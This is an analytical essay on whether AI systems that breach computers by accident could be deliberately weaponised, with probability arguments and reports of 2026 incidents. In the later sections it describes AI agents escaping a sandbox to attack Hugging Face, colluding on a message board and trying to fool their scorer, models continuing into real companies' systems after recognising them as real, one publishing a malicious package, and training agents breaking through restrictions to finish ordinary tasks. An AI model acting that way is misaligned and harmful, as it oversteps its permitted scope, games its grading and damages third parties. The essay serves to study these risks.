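# If an AI Can Hack by Accident, Can People Use It as a Weapon? The Argument and Its Consequences for Finding Vulnerabilities

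## Terms needed: flaws, exploits, AI agents and AGI

The equal-ease claim is that if an artificial intelligence (AI) system can break into secure computers by accident, people can make it do so on purpose at least as easily. The independence claim is that the flaws such a system would use exist, and anyone able to exploit them can do so, whether or not anybody ever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. If both claims hold, AI hacking can be dangerous before AGI exists, and defenders can start finding and fixing the flaws now. Whether they hold depends heavily on what the terms mean. "Hacking" can mean noticing a mistake in a program, building something that exploits it, or carrying out a whole attack, and a system may be good at one of these and poor at another. "By accident" is also ambiguous, since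 an AI system can take a long series of competent steps towards an outcome nobody wanted.

### One flaw, from mistake to fix

In a hypothetical office building with electronic locks, staff and visitors hold a pass to a reader, and a program checks the pass against the building's rules before opening the door. One rule is that a visitor's pass stops working at the end of the day. The programmer who wrote the expiry check made a mistake, so the program skips the check and unlocks the door if a pass has no expiry date. Nobody notices, because the front desk normally prints a date on every pass.

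This is a vulnerability, or flaw, meaning a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a page from an American centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, lists unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, as well as configuration and design decisions. The building would be just as vulnerable if the code were perfect but the installer had left the factory password on the control box. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions, and several cover a weakness that someone may exploit on purpose or set off by accident. For example, a visitor whose pass was printed without a date could walk in the next morning without knowing anything was wrong.

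An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to get a forbidden result. In the door example, it would be a pass with no date that the reader otherwise accepts as genuine. Making an exploit is a separate job from finding the flaw, because the maker has to know how the passes work and satisfy every check that the programmer got right.

Until the lock manufacturer learns of the mistake, it is a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, instead counts a flaw as a zero-day until the vendor issues a fix. Meanwhile, a second person may find the same mistake independently, which is called rediscovery, and may or may not tell the manufacturer.

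If someone does, the manufacturer corrects the expiry check and sends out a patch, a new version of the faulty code. The flaw is now known, and attackers can still use it against every building whose manager has not installed the patch. Managers are then in a race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The NCSC wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

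An exploit is one step in an attack chain, the full sequence from choosing a target to achieving the intended effect. In the same way, a thief seldom wants only an open door. If he wants a client's file from the fourth floor, he has to choose the building, get hold of a pass, avoid the guard, find the right room and leave before anyone reacts.

### Finding a flaw, using it, finishing an attack

Security researchers treat vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw) and exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working exploit) as different skills, and AI systems do not necessarily improve at both together. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index of about fifteen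 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Epoch AI could not say how large the advance in discovery was, because the number of recorded flaws at 21 notable organisations rose steeply after the release, but spending on the search had probably risen steeply too.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far a finding is from a usable exploit. Their benchmark takes 430 tasks built on existing flaws and divides each into an explanation of the flaw, a proof of concept and an exploit. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real; for the door system, it might be a lock clicking open on a workbench. Three security experts graded the proofs of concept on a four-level scale, with the top grade for those that left an attacker almost nothing to do. The team then asked two AI models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to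 write exploits with and without the proof of concept.

At the top grade, having the proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 of 27 to 26, and MiMo's from 21 to 26. One grade down, DeepSeek's rose from 14 of 24 to 17, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. On nine flaws where the proof of concept showed only that the faulty code was reachable, neither model produced an exploit. The samples are small, and both models had the source code and a description of the flaw throughout, so the experiment covers only what happens after a flaw is discovered. Even so, how close a demonstrated flaw was to a finished weapon varied widely from one flaw to another.

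An attack requires more than a working exploit. According to an overview by IEEE, the engineers' association, a vulnerability does harm only if someone able to exploit it also has a path to reach it. To test whether an AI system can carry out a whole attack, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. The system gets an objective and has to find and carry out every step needed to achieve it. Epoch AI cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed one range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

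Until recently, all this was expensive human work. RUSI, a British defence think tank, puts the price of an exploit for an unknown browser flaw at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. It says specialists often took months or years to find, validate and weaponise such a flaw.

### Agents, tools and sandboxes

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to a program, called a harness, that lets its output act on other software. The harness gives the model a written task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request naming a tool and its input. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. This loop continues until the task is done or the budget runs out. An agent can therefore complete many steps without a person's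 input at each one, as CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* explains.

What an agent can affect depends on the network its tools run on. An agent that audits the door program on an isolated laptop can at worst write an exploit. If its owner connects the same agent to the building's control system, it can open doors.

The only sure way to learn whether a model can break into something is to let it try, so testers use a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that holds only what they have put there, to keep attacks from affecting anything outside. Saebo and colleagues, for example, let agents probe vulnerable services over an isolated network with no internet access, then checked each submission against a fresh copy of the target. But a sandbox, like the door system, consists of software and configuration, and can have flaws too. According to Axios' *"Welcome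 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), worries about AI grew louder after the disclosure in July that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Developers also restrict the model directly through safeguards, the refusals, filters and access rules that limit what it will do for its users. Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. CBS News describes a procedure called abliteration that removes a model's refusals altogether. This is often unnecessary, since the three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused even the risky requests.

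### What counts as AGI

The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 paper from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human. A system trained extensively in every common occupation might meet OpenAI's definition but fail ARC Prize's because it couldn't learn a new kind of task as efficiently as a person.

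People disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is AGI. It was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with a plain harness that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's method of preserving the model's reasoning between steps. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The humans were members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its environments have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. It also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the plain harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

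On hacking tasks, the fair comparison for AI is with specialists. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits for 41 real flaws in a browser component. OpenAI has placed Astra at the "critical" level of its own cyber scale. According to Axios, a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Epoch AI judged that the earlier Mythos Preview was perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws.

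People in the industry still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and counts memory and learning from new experience among the abilities still missing.

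The definition of AGI affects what counts as evidence. If Astra is AGI, its feats are not evidence of what AI can do to computer systems in a world without AGI, and the independence claim has to rest on older or narrower systems and on human hackers. If Astra is not AGI, the same feats are among the best evidence that serious hacking ability can come before AGI. It is often clearer to set the label aside and ask about general capability, meaning what a model can do across many kinds of task, which evaluators often summarise in one score. The question is then separability, or how far a system can have either hacking ability or general capability without the other.

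### Accident, misuse and misalignment

An accident is harm that nobody who built or ran the system wanted. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately used the system to cause. Misalignment is when the system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. In the office building, the visitor with the misprinted pass is an example of an accident, and the thief is an example of misuse. A delivery robot that finds the undated pass and uses it to get in because it was told to take a parcel upstairs would be misaligned if its owner expected it to respect locked doors. Misalignment can cause accidents, but they can also happen without it. For example, if an engineer leaves a test network connected to the internet, an agent may cause an accident while following its instructions exactly.

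An accidental breach occurs when an AI system enters another system that neither its developer nor its user meant it to enter. "Accidental" describes what those people intended, and the break-in may still have been skilful or persistent. Deliberate weaponisation means that people use an AI system to cause a chosen harm to a chosen target, and can do so reliably enough to plan on it, which a single lucky entry does not establish.

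Krueger (2023) objects to this division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He was writing about AI as a threat to human survival, but his complaint applies more widely. He argues that "accident" suggests something unforeseeable and so excuses developers who "should have known better", while "misuse" suggests a malicious person who got exactly what they wanted. He expects most of the danger to come from reckless deployment by people who accept some risk to everyone for a large private gain, which fits neither word. He calls such risk structural and compares it to climate change. He later added that his main objection is to using the two words as if they covered all the risks.

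Other AI researchers objected in the replies. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to distinguish outcomes the designers intended from ones they never wanted. But he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover every case, such as a war in which both sides' AI systems do as their generals ask and humanity dies in the crossfire.

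Part of this quarrel is about the connotations of a word. For break-ins, the line Byrnes wants is usually easy to draw, because somebody either chose the target or did not. Krueger's objection is stronger when applied to the earlier decisions that make a break-in possible. A company that trains a model to hack, tests it in a weak sandbox and then hurries to sell access makes both an accidental breach and deliberate weaponisation more likely. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, whose 2019 article on structural risk is quoted in one of the replies, want analysts to ask whether a technology produces "dual-use capabilities that could easily diffuse". Someone who sorts each incident into accident or misuse has no reason to ask that question.

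## The argument from accident to weapon, premise by premise

Suppose an AI agent with an ordinary job, such as tidying a company's files, breaks into a server that nobody asked it to touch. The equal-ease claim moves from there to the conclusion that someone could have made the agent break in on purpose with no more trouble. No canonical text sets out the steps in between, but the argument needs five premises:

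1. The ability to break in belongs to the system, whoever sets its goal.
2. People with bad aims can get the same system.
3. The system will comply with those people, or they can make it comply.
4. They can aim it at the target they want.
5. They can supply the rest of the attack.

The first premise is enough to show that deliberate use is possible. If the ability stays with the system when its goal changes, then someone who has the system could give it a hostile goal and get a break-in. But the only people able to do this may be engineers at the company that built it. "Possible" leaves open who could do it, to whom, at what cost and how often it would work. The claim of equal ease covers all of these, so it needs all five premises. Without access, an attacker can't use the system. Without compliance, the system refuses his request. If he can't aim it, it breaks into computers he has no interest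 in. And if he can't supply the rest of the attack, he gets in but doesn't know where the file he wants is or how to get it out.

Every premise is probably true for a state intelligence service, but several may be false for a teenager with a rented model. If each of the last four premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. In practice they are not independent, because money and skill make each of them more likely to be true.

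"Easy" also needs care, because nobody tries to have an accident. The sensible comparison is between how often a run of the system ends in a break-in that nobody wanted and how often it ends in the particular break-in an attacker wanted, taking into account what each run costs the attacker.

### What one break-in proves about ability

The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and could never do it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) cites him as an example of someone who does a thing without having the ability to do it. It also describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die has the simple ability to roll one, but doesn't control the result. An accidental breach proves that an AI has the simple ability to hack, but a weapon has to offer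 something closer to intentional ability.

Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which concerns how training improves reasoning, separates the tasks a model can solve reliably on a limited computing budget from those it gets right through "lucky guesses". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a consistent pattern over many similar test items, and warns that a single failure may only reflect an ambiguous question. By the same reasoning, a single success may not reflect a capability.

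The most useful definition for this argument comes from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin. Crudely, they say, a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The accident rate is then how often an agent tries multiplied by how often a try succeeds. Two agents might each breach something in one run out of 10,000. The first attempts a breach in one run in 1,000 and succeeds in one attempt in ten. The second attempts a breach in every run and succeeds once in 10,000. An instruction to attack makes the first agent try in every run, so its success rate rises a thousandfold without any gain in skill. The same instruction doesn't raise the second agent's success rate, because it was already trying every time.

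For this reason, the log of a breach is often better evidence than the rate. If the agent took a long series of competent steps and noticed and corrected its mistakes, luck is a poor explanation for the breach.

The first premise can also fail because an ability is tied to one goal. *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards instead, because it had no sensors at the back to register a bump. Schneier, a security technologist, counts this as a hack, but nobody could have turned the vacuum cleaner against another rule without retraining it. A language-model agent, however, reads its goal as text, so someone who replaces the text can direct the same knowledge of code and networks at a new goal. The premise is therefore much more likely to hold for today's agents than for the vacuum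 cleaner.

The argument also depends on what "the system" includes. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around it as background conditions, including content filters and the harness that carries out its commands. On this view, a filter does not remove an ability, just as packing a glass in foam does not stop it being fragile. But the same view gives a reason to doubt the argument for some accidents. If a breach happened because an engineer left a test network open, or because the harness had unusual permissions, then someone else who gets the model does not get everything that made the breach possible.

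### Power, whoever holds it

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a similar argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he writes that the underlying danger is the power such machines confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". This is the first premise applied to everything an ASI could do. He also defends something close to the premises about access and compliance. He says developers can use the techniques behind safe models to build less safe ones, and he expects militaries and some open-source groups to want models without the usual restrictions.

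Nielsen doesn't need the premise about aim, because his main example is a doomsday cultist who asks an ASI for a virus. The cultist wants everyone dead, so it hardly matters who catches the virus first. But most people who break into computers want something from a particular target.

Two of Nielsen's cases count against the claim that the rest of the attack is equally easy. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific expertise. Police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. In the other case, at least two people worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons after a leading weapons designer said it could be done. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Nielsen replies that ASI would greatly reduce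 the expertise and resources such projects require. That may well be right, but he assumes that ASI exists, so his argument does not show that a present-day hacking agent would do the same for a burglar.

He claims that who is in control is not fundamental to whether ASI threatens humanity. He rejects the readings that rogue ASI won't happen and that misuse is his real worry. He also does not claim that misuse is as easy as accident.

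A second argument concerns the planning that an attack requires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the threat to humanity's survival comes from AI systems that combine advanced capability, planning and an accurate understanding of what power would let them do. One reply is that people can supply the planning and the understanding. An intelligence agency would then decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures, and the AI would only carry out those decisions. Such a catastrophe could happen earlier than the one Carlsmith describes because the AI would need fewer abilities.

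Stuxnet is the historical precedent, although it involved no AI. The United States used this program to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The program had no goals or plans of its own, so it illustrates how people can supply the agency a tool lacks and use it deliberately. It doesn't show that such use is easy, because the operation required years of planning and detailed intelligence. If an AI system can break in but cannot plan an operation, the operation may still take nearly as much work as before.

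Schneier distinguishes an AI that someone instructs to find and exploit flaws from one that hacks inadvertently, and Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports that the second concerns him more. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* gives his reason: "we might never know it happened". Because accidental hacks can go undetected, any count of them may be too low, but that does not make deliberate hacking harder to bring about.

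### Hitting something, and hitting the chosen target

Simple arithmetic can test the premise about aim. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends with the agent inside some outside system, and each run is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance of a breach in one run, the chance of at least one breach in *N* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 100,000 runs, that is 99.995%, and the company running the agent should expect about ten breaches.

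Suppose a thief wants to get into one particular system, and an undirected run is equally likely to hit any of 1,000 systems. The chance that a given run hits his target is 1 in 10 million. If he starts 1,000 undirected runs, his chance of success is about 0.01%. To have an even chance within 1,000 attempts, he needs a success rate of about 0.07% per attempt, roughly 6,900 times the rate for undirected runs.

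In another of Kenny's examples, he can pick a card that is either red or black from an ordinary pack on request, but he cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one. Similarly, an agent may be able to breach some system among 1,000 without being able to breach any particular one on request.

But the figure of 6,900 looks more formidable than it is, because it combines a lack of aim with a lack of skill:

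| Chance per attempt against the named system | Chance of success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.00001% (undirected) | 0.01% |
| 0.01% (aimed, but no more skilful) | 9.5% |
| 0.07% | 50% |
| 0.3% | 95% |

If the thief can point every run at his target, which may take one line of instructions, and the target is no harder than average, his success rate rises by a factor of 1,000. He then needs a rate only about seven times higher, or about 6,900 attempts instead of 1,000. If he wants a result he can plan on, he needs a higher rate still, since a 95% chance of success within 1,000 attempts takes a rate of about 0.3%.

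Whether aiming helps this much depends on why breaches are rare. The agent may need a lucky run, in which case more runs against the same target will eventually work. Or few systems may have a flaw the agent can use. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 systems have such a flaw. If the thief's target is one of the other 990, every attempt will fail. Before he starts, he has a 1% chance of having picked a system the agent can breach, and making more attempts doesn't raise it.

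A criminal who will extort any company he can get into does not have this problem. He can let the agent search until it finds one of the ten. The agent's accidental behavior is already most of what he wants from it.

One real count is available to compare with the invented rate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's count on his blog as six runs out of the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. These were tests of hacking ability, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent would break into something while tidying files. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so the assumption that all targets are equally likely also fails. Something about a task or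 its set-up can make accidents more likely to affect a particular organisation, even if nobody chose it as a target.

### What a deliberate user adds

Someone who wants a break-in can help the agent in ways that no accident does. The argument so far has assumed that the thief offers little except persistence.

A user who wants an agent to hack can tell it to. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out of a model, from absent ones, which require further training. If an agent's hacking ability is latent, it may hack far more often when asked than it does by accident. If the ability is absent, better instructions will not help.

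He may also have the target's source code. The agent can then study the program, and he can set up a private copy to practise on. An expert can tell the agent which ideas are hopeless and supply a step that it keeps getting wrong. How much all this helps depends on how often the agent would succeed alone. If it would succeed in half its attempts, help can at most double the rate. An agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has far more room to improve, but an expert who can raise its success rate to one half is probably supplying much of the skill himself.

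A deliberate user can also often skip the barriers that an agent must get past to escape by accident. An attacker who runs his own copy of the agent has no reason to put it in a sandbox. He can connect it to the internet, turn off any monitoring and give it whatever tools it needs.

Retries help an attacker, but each attempt against a live system may also alert its defenders. Suppose an attempt has a 0.07% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the attacker locked out for good. Even if he keeps trying indefinitely, his chance of succeeding before the lockout is only about 6.5% (0.07 divided by 1.07). This problem doesn't arise for accidents spread across many organisations, because no single defender sees more than a few of them. An attacker with a private copy of the system also largely avoids it, since he can fail there as often as he likes and touch the real system only when he has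 an attack that works.

A deliberate attack can be much easier to bring about than an accidental one when the agent is skilled but seldom attacks unprompted, and the attacker has time to prepare. But if the accident depended on luck or an unusually weak system, deliberately getting into a strong system can be much harder.

### A lock and a laboratory

Imagine a lock so badly made that any key will open it if jiggled for long enough. Sooner or later, a tenant who mistakes the door for his own will let himself into a neighbour's flat. A burglar can do whatever the tenant did. He can also buy a lock of the same make, learn which movements work best and come back when the neighbour is on holiday. Entering this flat on purpose is at least as easy as entering it by accident, because the burglar has access to everything the accident required and this is the flat he wants to enter.

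This is the best case for the equal-ease claim. Someone who wants a result can recreate the conditions that produced it by accident, and then improve on them. But the burglar needs the same conditions and the same door. The tenant's mistake doesn't help him if only one door in the building has the faulty lock and he wants the paintings in another flat.

A laboratory leak is different. A worker at a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus might catch it through a torn glove. An outsider who wanted to release the same virus would have to obtain it, keep it viable and find a way to spread it. The accident requires none of that work, because the laboratory has already assembled the virus, the equipment and the trained staff for its research. An employee with a key to the freezer has most of what he needs, so for him a deliberate release is nearly as easy as an accidental one. For everyone else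 it is far harder, although the virus is just as deadly either way. Nielsen can therefore be right that the danger lies in the power, whoever wields it, even though the claim that deliberate harm is as easy as accidental harm is false for most people.

Whether an AI breach is more like the laboratory or the lock depends largely on where it happened. A breach by an unreleased model that broke out of its developer's test facility with its safeguards switched off is closer to the laboratory, while one by a model that anyone can download, using ordinary tools, is closer to the lock. The same model can go from the first case to the second when its developer publishes it.

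An accident also changes how hard it is to do the same thing deliberately afterwards. Nielsen mentions that researchers in the 2000s accidentally engineered a form of mousepox that killed every mouse vaccinated against the disease. Anyone who wanted such a virus then knew that it could exist. An attacker who reads about an AI breach can likewise learn that an approach works and skip much of the search. But the victim also learns about the flaw and can fix it. If everyone affected fixes it quickly, deliberate use becomes harder than it was before the accident.

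### From weapon back to accident

People can sometimes use an AI system to hack on purpose even if it could never do so by accident, so the argument does not work in reverse. For example, a model on an isolated laptop can write exploits for someone who carries them elsewhere, but it cannot enter another system itself. A system can cause an accidental breach only if it acts without a person's approval at each step, has a route to the outside, and has something in its task or training that leads it there.

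Where those conditions hold, the chance of an accident depends heavily on the number of runs. If developers cut the accident rate from one run in 10,000 to one in a million, the chance of at least one breach in 100,000 runs falls from near certainty to about 9.5%. But if customers then start ten million runs, a breach is nearly certain again. A widely used agent is likely to cause accidents because it acts on its own, very often, with some small chance of going wrong each time. Its value to criminals is a separate matter, though a criminal's agent can have accidents too. An agent sent to attack a particular firm may end up inside a supplier's network that the criminal never meant to touch.

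A better inference is that if deliberate use is at least as easy as accident, a system that cannot break in when people try hard to make it is unlikely to do so when nobody is trying. Testers rely on something like this when they ask a model to hack a set of targets and take its failure as reassurance. The reasoning is fairly good as far as skill goes, because an agent will seldom do by accident what it can't do with clear instructions, source code and a hundred retries. But the testers chose the targets, and an agent in everyday use may come across thousands of systems, some of which may be far weaker than anything in the test.

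## Breaches that AI systems made without being told to

Between April and July 2026, AI models broke into the working systems of several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These breaches are the most obvious evidence for the premise of the equal-ease claim, that an AI system can break into secure computers by accident. But most of the models were taking hacking tests at the time, and some carried on after recognising that their target was real, so the strength of this evidence depends on what was accidental about the breaches.

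### Four senses of "accidental"

Suppose the manager of the office building rents a robot to test her locks, and it opens a door in the building next door. Neither she nor the robot's manufacturer intended this. The robot has also gone outside its permitted scope, because her contract covers only her own building. These facts don't settle whether it was aiming at that door. It may have picked the neighbour's door on purpose, mistaken it for one of the manager's, or knocked it open while working on another.

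A breach can be accidental because the developer didn't intend it, because the user didn't intend it, because it fell outside the permitted scope, or because the model wasn't aiming at the system it entered. A breach often meets some of these conditions but not others. When a criminal uses a rented model to break into a bank, the user intends the break-in but the developer doesn't. If the instructions set no limits, a breach can surprise everyone without breaking a stated rule. Evidence of what a model was aiming at comes mostly from the reasoning it writes while working out its next step, and that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

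### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a named flaw in a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out getting the flag any other way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had begun exchanging messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

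OpenAI's technical report says the containment failed and the agents reached the internet. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. Some of the flaws they used were previously unknown. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

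About 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. According to METR, though, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which complies with almost any request.

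METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway, partly to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Before METR's review, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

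OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would help them fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

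METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

The attack was accidental only in that OpenAI didn't intend it and the agents' instructions didn't permit it. The agents chose Hugging Face for a reason and kept working until they got in. This is much closer to attacking a chosen target than to attacking whatever happens to be weak, though it took hundreds of agents and a large computing budget.

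### Real companies mistaken for props

The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden flag. The security testing company Irregular ran the test environment, which a mistake had left connected to the internet. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models, but the models being tested still had their safety training.

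In one exercise, the made-up target company had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the made-up company, found the real one and broke in, eventually reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four runs. In each, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but didn't stop. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

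An unreleased research model also failed to reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the application was real. Of these cases, this one is closest to an undirected agent breaching whichever system it can.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry for the fictional company to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that scans such packages for malware. The code sent back the security company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the systems of a company it had no prior information about. Earlier, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because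 the year on the systems was 2026.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar mistake in August. One of its models, also in a test run by Irregular, had broken into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access. The model found credentials for the site and used them. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers, which OpenAI didn't name.

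Most of these breaches are accidental in roughly the way that shooting a farmer is accidental when an archer mistakes him for a scarecrow. The archer aims at the farmer but doesn't mean to shoot anyone. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair to the research model, which stopped when it worked out where it was. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

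The cases also differ in the skill they required. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. These breaches are therefore poor evidence about well-defended systems, while the attack on Hugging Face is much better.

### An accident of target

In all these cases, testers had told the model to hack, and the accident was that it hacked the wrong target. The cases therefore can't show that an AI system starts hacking by accident.

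A hacking test makes the agent try to break in on nearly every run, so a breach during the test is evidence that the agent hacks well and that the testers contained it poorly. It is only weak evidence of how often the agent would try to hack while doing other work.

This makes part of the equal-ease claim easier to defend. The accidents began while these models were hacking on instruction, so there is direct evidence that they will do it. But the instructions came from developers and their testing partners, who had unreleased models or could switch off the usual filters, and an outsider may have neither advantage.

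### Break-ins that began with ordinary work

OpenAI's technical report also describes agents working on tasks unrelated to hacking tests. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked documents, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to break into an internal service to get online, but failed. Five days later, another agent couldn't find a protein database file it needed, so it looked on Hugging Face using a stranger's access token that was already exposed online.

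Two other agents got round a restriction. One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, then copied it into its answer. The other had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make it show a particular time, which the site offered no way to do. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time.

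These cases are much better evidence that a system can hack by accident. The agents were asked for a piece of software or a post, and they broke in to deliver it. The cases also suggest how the habit develops. An agent gets a task that it can't complete as set, explores its surroundings and finds a way past a restriction. The grader checks the result and rewards it, and training makes the same behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

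Impossible tasks also played a large part in that attack. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that had been solved.

The ordinary cases are still modest, and all of them except the use of the stranger's token took place inside OpenAI's own systems. METR's inquiry excluded the incidents that happened during training, so the evidence for those comes from OpenAI alone. The two successes also came from models involved in the Hugging Face attack. These models could already hack well when asked, so the successes show skilled systems hacking unasked rather than an unskilled system breaking in by luck.

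The table classifies the main cases. "Yes" means that the breach was accidental in that sense.

| Model and system entered | Assigned task | Hacking task? | Unintended by developer? | Unintended by user? | Outside permitted scope? | Not aimed at by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents: Hugging Face's production systems | Exploit a named flaw in a test program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against explicit instructions | No |
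| Claude Opus 4.7: a company's systems and database | Capture the flag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the prompt set no limit | No; at first mistaken for part of the test |
| Claude Mythos 5: a security company | Capture the flag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the prompt set no limit | Yes at first entry; no afterwards |
| Anthropic research model: a company's application | Capture the flag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the prompt set no limit | No; mistaken for part of the test |
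| OpenAI model in Irregular's test: a website | Capture the flag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; mistaken for part of the test |
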